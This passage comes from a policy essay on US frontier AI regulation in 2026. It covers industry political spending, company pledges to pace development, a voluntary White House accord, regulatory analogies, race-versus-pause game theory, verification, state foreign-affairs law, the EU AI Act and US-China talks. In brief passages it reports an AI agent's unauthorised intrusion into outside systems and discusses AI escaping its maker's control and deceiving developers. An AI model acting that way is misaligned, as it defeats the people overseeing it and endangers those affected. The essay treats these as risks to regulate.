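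Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always agree with it. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another major beneficiary, called for federal guardrails. Working on state AI legislation also did not stop Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, from being elected to the House.

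Industry money may still succeed in blocking bills, which takes fewer votes than passing them. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future intends to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, so members of the new Congress have to consider their next election as well as the last one.

### Companies and employees who want a slower pace

The companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it. Anthropic also supplied half of the $80 million that Public First's fundraising arm had collected, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Meta, by contrast, set up its own super PAC partly to fight state AI rules.

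A company worried about its rivals can have a good reason to support a law, because the law binds them too. But Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by supporting such modest laws, so their support does not show that they would accept a law that delayed their best models.

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

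Three days after the essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He holds that each company can decide when to wait, whereas Amodei wants companies to coordinate so that none has to wait alone.

AI company employees have also pressed for a slower pace, including in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million earlier in the year, but after Bores lost, he withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million amid what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI employees. Developers may worry about losing researchers as well as losing the race to China.

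These statements weaken the claim that companies will never accept limits, but companies risk little by making them when the president has already refused to act. Embedded evaluators don't slow a company's training, so agreeing on an actual pace would be a much harder test of the companies' sincerity.

### What the White House accord binds anyone to

On September 29, the day he vowed never to stifle AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, summarises it as a voluntary agreement on internal and external reviews.

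The accord is not legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, but a company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. By contrast, from 2028 Illinois can sue a large developer that skips its annual audit.

State law could give parts of the accord some force. If a developer promised in its safety framework to use an external auditor, SB 53 would require it to keep that promise, at least until it changed the framework. A company that falsely claimed to have been audited might also break state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both possibilities depend on the state laws surviving, so the accord is a weak substitute for them.

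The accord is consistent with the objection, because a voluntary promise was the most this White House would accept. But companies that have publicly agreed to outside auditors will struggle to claim that a compulsory audit would make America lose the race.

### Do the incidents of 2026 change what can pass?

The frontier AI rules enacted so far place little burden on developers, and most stricter proposals have failed. This suggests that politicians accept safety rules unless those rules could slow a company down, as we would expect if the race objection is right.

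A more hopeful interpretation is that these laws reflect what seemed possible before the summer of 2026, and that the incidents since then have made stronger regulation possible. Company leaders have changed their public positions. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Under Lori Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, developers would also face audit and disclosure rules on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work.

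The timing doesn't yet support this interpretation. Illinois enacted the strictest of the three laws on July 6, five days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, and California's later laws on auditing are voluntary. Public support for caution was already about 80 percent in the 2025 polls, before the incidents. But legislators have had little opportunity to pass a stricter law since the incidents, because California's legislature finished its regular session at the end of August and most others had finished earlier.

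The 2027 legislative sessions will provide better evidence of whether fear of losing the race blocks regulation. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November and now hold 30 governorships. If only rules that place a light burden on developers can pass, some of these states will copy SB 53, but sponsors will have to remove any test that could delay a release. The industry may also try to weaken Illinois's audit requirement before audits begin. If the incidents have made stricter rules politically possible, at least one state will probably adopt a rule that can delay a model, such as mandatory testing before release. States will probably also be willing to close the gap that made it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

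More state laws modeled on SB 53 would fit both interpretations, and so would a federal bill killed by Trump's veto. The most informative cases will be strong bills in states with sympathetic governors, and Doug Fiefia's second attempt in Utah, where a Republican legislature would have to defy the White House to pass it. If those bills fail, we will need to know why, since a legislator may oppose a bill because of concern about China, pressure from donors or bad drafting.

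### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Predictions about what can pass also influence what passes. Suppose a bill on compulsory testing needs 21 votes in a state senate of 40 members. Fifteen senators will support it whatever happens. Ten more like the bill but will vote for it only if they expect it to pass, because they don't want to anger donors for nothing. The bill gets 25 votes and passes if everyone expects it to pass, but gets only 15 and fails if everyone expects it to fail, so either prediction would turn out to be correct.

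Leading the Future's campaign against Bores could matter more than the seat itself because it could make other politicians afraid to support AI regulation. Bores predicted that his defeat would have a "chilling effect" on every statehouse and congressional office, and claimed that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject. The November results gave politicians some reason to be less afraid. Repeating that regulation is impossible could make them afraid again, even if the people saying it favour regulation.

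Expecting regulation to pass can't remove every obstacle to it. Trump can still veto a bill, and a bill that is four votes short in the Senate will still fail. But a failed bill can make a later one easier to pass, as SB 1047 did for SB 53.

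## Can domestic rules hold without an international agreement?

A national safety rule can last without a treaty if it puts little burden on developers, because a rival that ignores it gains little. Disclosure laws like California's SB 53 impose this kind of light burden. A rule that delayed American models by months would be harder to keep if China did not match it, since American developers would lose more ground to Chinese rivals and press harder for repeal. Such a rule might survive if the United States persuaded other countries to follow by acting first.

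Economists have reasons to expect that acting before an international agreement could either help or hinder cooperation. Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) showed that a country that commits to cutting pollution before negotiations can weaken its bargaining position so much that total pollution rises. On the other hand, a working rule shows other governments that the rule is affordable, and companies that already obey it have a reason to want their foreign competitors to face it too. The history of regulating ozone-depleting gases offers some evidence for both views.

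### From Oregon to Montreal

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Regulation then moved from one state to the world in twelve years:

- June 1975. Oregon enacted the first state ban on aerosol sprays containing CFCs. It took effect in March 1977.
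- March 1978. Federal regulators banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols nationwide, with the ban taking effect in stages from late 1978.
- September 16, 1987. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFC use. It took effect on January 1, 1989.

The early American ban both hindered and helped the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that talks stalled in the mid-1980s because each side proposed the controls it already had. The United States and its allies wanted an aerosol ban, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. But in 1986 the main American industry group endorsed international limits, partly because it feared that Washington would otherwise tighten the rules for American companies alone.

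The treaty's drafters also protected countries that joined early. The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. It then barred members from importing CFCs from countries that stayed out.

AI is a harder case. Spray manufacturers had cheap substitutes, and a country that gave up CFC aerosols did not fear that its rival would gain a military advantage. Inspectors could also track a physical product made in a limited number of factories. Oregon's ban shows that a state law can start a process that ends in a treaty, but it required a much smaller sacrifice than a limit on training would.

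### A carbon market that leaked

Ten north-eastern and mid-Atlantic states opened a carbon market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in 2009. Power plants in those states must hold an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit, which makes their electricity more expensive. Plants in neighbouring states without a carbon price can sell more power to the same customers as a result. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions in those neighbouring states "leakage".

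Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff, in *Leakage in Regional Environmental Policy* (2018), estimated that leakage cancelled about half of the market's effect, because coal plants in the member states ran less while gas plants in nearby states such as Pennsylvania ran more. The estimate is uncertain because gas prices were also falling at the time. The market's monitoring reports show where the region's electricity comes from, but not how much of the change the carbon price caused.

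The market leaked because it charged for the electricity that members produced rather than the electricity they used. California's carbon market also covers imported electricity, which gives companies less reason to buy from outside the state. The state frontier laws are closer to this approach when they cover any developer that serves the state's residents. Leakage in AI would come mainly from developers abroad and from models that companies keep for internal use.

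Leakage could also do more damage in AI than in carbon markets. If rising emissions elsewhere cancel half of a carbon market's cuts, the other half still reduces harm, because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever a plant emits it. With AI, a single reckless developer outside the rules could cause a catastrophe on its own.

### Acting first without giving up the lead

A country can limit the risk of acting first by adopting a rule that tightens when others follow. In the two-country race described earlier, where each side loses 100 in a disaster, a country gets 71 by racing against a careful rival and 50 if both are careful. If the rival has credibly promised to match its choice, the country gets only 20 by racing, so it does better by being careful. Congress could, for example, require disclosure now and add compulsory testing before release once China adopted an equivalent test.

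But the condition might never be met. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to the higher target. An AI law would face the same argument over what is comparable. China already assesses public AI services before release, but mainly for forbidden content, and American developers would say that this is not comparable to testing for dangerous abilities. The condition would have to name particular tests, and someone would have to confirm that China was running them.

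A country can also set conditions on access to its market or its chips. Congress could require every model offered to Americans, including Chinese models, to pass the same tests, so that the rule did not favour foreign developers in the US market. The Commerce Department could allow exports of advanced chips only to companies that accepted safety inspections.

Access to American chips is a poor reward for accepting inspections if Washington is withholding chips to stay ahead. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese company has little reason to open its data centres to inspectors if it expects to be refused chips anyway. China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to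 contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the latest American chip rules, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire within weeks. Conditions on market access avoid some of these problems, but they do not stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model whose weights are public.

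The easiest approach is to develop safety methods and share them freely. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A method for detecting when a model deceives its developers could be as useful to Chinese developers as to American ones.

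A rival could run a shared test, find a serious problem and release the model anyway, since sharing a test does not oblige anyone to act on the result. Safer methods can also encourage everyone to go faster, as Gan's model of competing laboratories suggests, though most of the benefit remained in his calculations. Methods like these would still be useful without an agreement, and any treaty would need them.

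### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

The most ambitious proposal is for countries to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all economically important mental work. Critics say each country would cheat even if all of them would be better off stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that this would happen only under some conditions.

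In the model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both. Pausing removes that danger but slows the country down. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loser gets whatever share of the benefits the winner cannot keep. Each country loses C in a disaster, so if C is 3, a disaster is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

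Applying the paper's formulas to four cases gives these ranges for C:

| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: either outcome is stable | Above 8.9 |
| Evenly matched, loser still gets 30% | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: either outcome is stable | Above 5.9 |
| Evenly matched, winner takes all, technology twice as uncertain | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: either outcome is stable | Above 2.2 |
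| Leader wins 90% of the time if both choose alike, winner takes all | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7: leader pauses, rival races | Above 3.7 |

When the countries are evenly matched, there is a wide range in which each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race. In that range, an agreement could lead both to pause. If one country is clearly ahead, a rule that binds only that country can make sense. Suppose C is 2. If the leader pauses while its rival races, its chance of winning falls from 90 to 67 percent, but the chance of disaster falls from 15 to 5 percent. The leader prefers that trade and would keep its rule without a treaty. Nobody knows whether a lead of several months, like the American one, amounts to a 90 percent chance of winning.

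Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Each country chooses only once, the race ends when either side succeeds, and the model treats a country as a single decision-maker, although an American president may care more about the next election than about the long-term national interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

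The model also has a more basic limit, which is that a country that pauses can still win. It therefore describes a careful slowdown better than a ban on building superintelligence. Under a lasting ban nobody would win, so countries would need a stronger reason to comply.

The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a pause more likely. Its evidence comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, when leading researchers signed warnings and governments held safety summits and founded safety institutes. CSIS describes a later shift in the other direction. The summits in Paris and India dropped "safety" from their names, and Britain and the United States renamed their institutes. The incidents of 2026 may have revived the concern, but the trend is less steady than the paper suggests.

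### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a stronger conclusion by starting from what supporters of a race believe. Those supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is dangerous in three ways:

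- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten its own maker if it escaped control.
- Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power at home, which could end democratic government.

On this view, countries prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. They think the belief that makes the prize so large also makes C large, so the countries are never in the column of the table where racing is the only stable outcome.

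Supporters of a race can answer that governments may not be as well informed as the argument against racing assumes. A Chinese leadership that did not take superintelligence seriously would not attack American data centres or see any reason to sign a treaty. Supporters can also reject the assumption that winning would bring a decisive advantage, and justify the race by ordinary economic gains, which the argument does not address. The argument works best against people who compare AI to the atomic bomb.

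Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. But the American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. An American president would find that plan hard to ignore, even though one company's plan does not establish government policy.

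### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. Arms control has worked best under those conditions. Their description fits the present industry poorly, though it would suit a secret military programme. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to the public, and a data centre can switch between serving customers and training a new model within a day, so inspectors would have to monitor commercial development.

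Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They question whether governments would accept the monitoring a moratorium would require, and note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave inspectors with nothing distinctive to look for.

Verifying an international agreement may still be possible for some years, while the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips. Those chips come from few factories and use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Inspectors could check how many chips a data centre held and how long those chips worked together on one job, without seeing the model. Inspections would probably catch a large, open violation but could miss a smaller project or secret progress in algorithms. Weak verification is a strong objection to a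 permanent ban but a weaker one to an agreement that only had to last until safety research caught up.

### What a state may do abroad

California cannot negotiate such an agreement. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for "any Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Courts have not applied the clause to every arrangement, and mainly ask whether an agreement increases the states' power at the expense of the federal government.

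Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with national foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the president discretion over them, and the state law undermined that arrangement. A state that refused to buy AI from companies with Chinese customers could face a similar legal problem.

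*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for the frontier laws because it concerned disclosure. To help Holocaust survivors and their families, California had required insurers to publish information about policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The president's agreements with European governments favoured voluntary settlements. The Court ruled five to four that California's law conflicted with the president's policy, although nothing in the agreements expressly overrode state law.

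SB 53 doesn't single out any country, and no current international agreement on AI conflicts with it. But if a president agreed with China that companies would report AI incidents only to national governments, a developer could cite *Garamendi* against the states' reporting rules. A president's general wish for lighter regulation would give the developer a much weaker case, because the Court in *Garamendi* relied on a specific policy that the president had pursued through agreements with other countries.

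States have more freedom to coordinate than these cases suggest. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, so companies could use allowances from either market. The Trump administration sued over the agreement in 2019. In March 2020 federal judge William Shubb held that it was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because each side could change its own rules or leave. In July he also rejected the claim that the link interfered with foreign affairs. The government dropped its appeal under President Biden, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

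A state could probably use the same approach for AI. California and a foreign regulator could recognise each other's auditors or accept the same safety framework, as long as each could withdraw freely. A binding promise to limit training if a foreign country did so would be much riskier in court.

### Europe's powers over the same developers

The European Union's AI Act serves in large part as a foreign counterpart to the state laws. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. They cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

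The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which none of the state frontier laws allows. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models and risks than any state law, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

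The EU rules also apply to Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. Z.ai's revenue is too low for most of SB 53's duties to apply, but the EU rules for systemic-risk models have no minimum revenue. The EU rules are therefore the closest thing to a common standard for American and Chinese companies, at least for products they offer in Europe.

The Commission has had these powers for only about four months, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A model that an American developer uses only internally may never come under the act. The Trump administration has also threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so the Commission might hesitate to withdraw a leading American model. If it did, the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

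CSIS finds that American and European rules both require developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. A developer that meets the European rules therefore has much of what it needs to comply with SB 53. If Congress weakened the state laws, companies that sell in Europe would still have to do most of this work, though American officials would have less access to it and no power to enforce the European rules.

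### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit development. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's account lists both the dialogue and the channel among eight points of consensus.

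Before travelling to China in November, Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The account in Chinese state media was less specific. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should cooperate on safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

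The Straits Times reports that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Keeping people in charge of military decisions would reduce one serious danger, but it would not affect how companies train or release their models. Sharing testing methods is more relevant to frontier safety, and neither side would have to give up much to do it.

A more demanding agreement looks unlikely soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks neither country has much reason to stop, because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

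Even the incident channel depends on domestic law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. No comprehensive federal law in the United States requires such reports, but California has required them since January, and its emergency office can pass them to Washington.

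California's definition would miss some of the incidents that are most important for the channel to cover. Triolo suggests that the countries might notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. As the Hugging Face intrusion showed, SB 53 may not require a developer to report such a case. Legislators could fix this by requiring a report whenever a frontier model breaks into an outside system, even if no one is injured. They could do this without China's agreement, and American officials would then be more likely to hear about an incident in time to warn Beijing.
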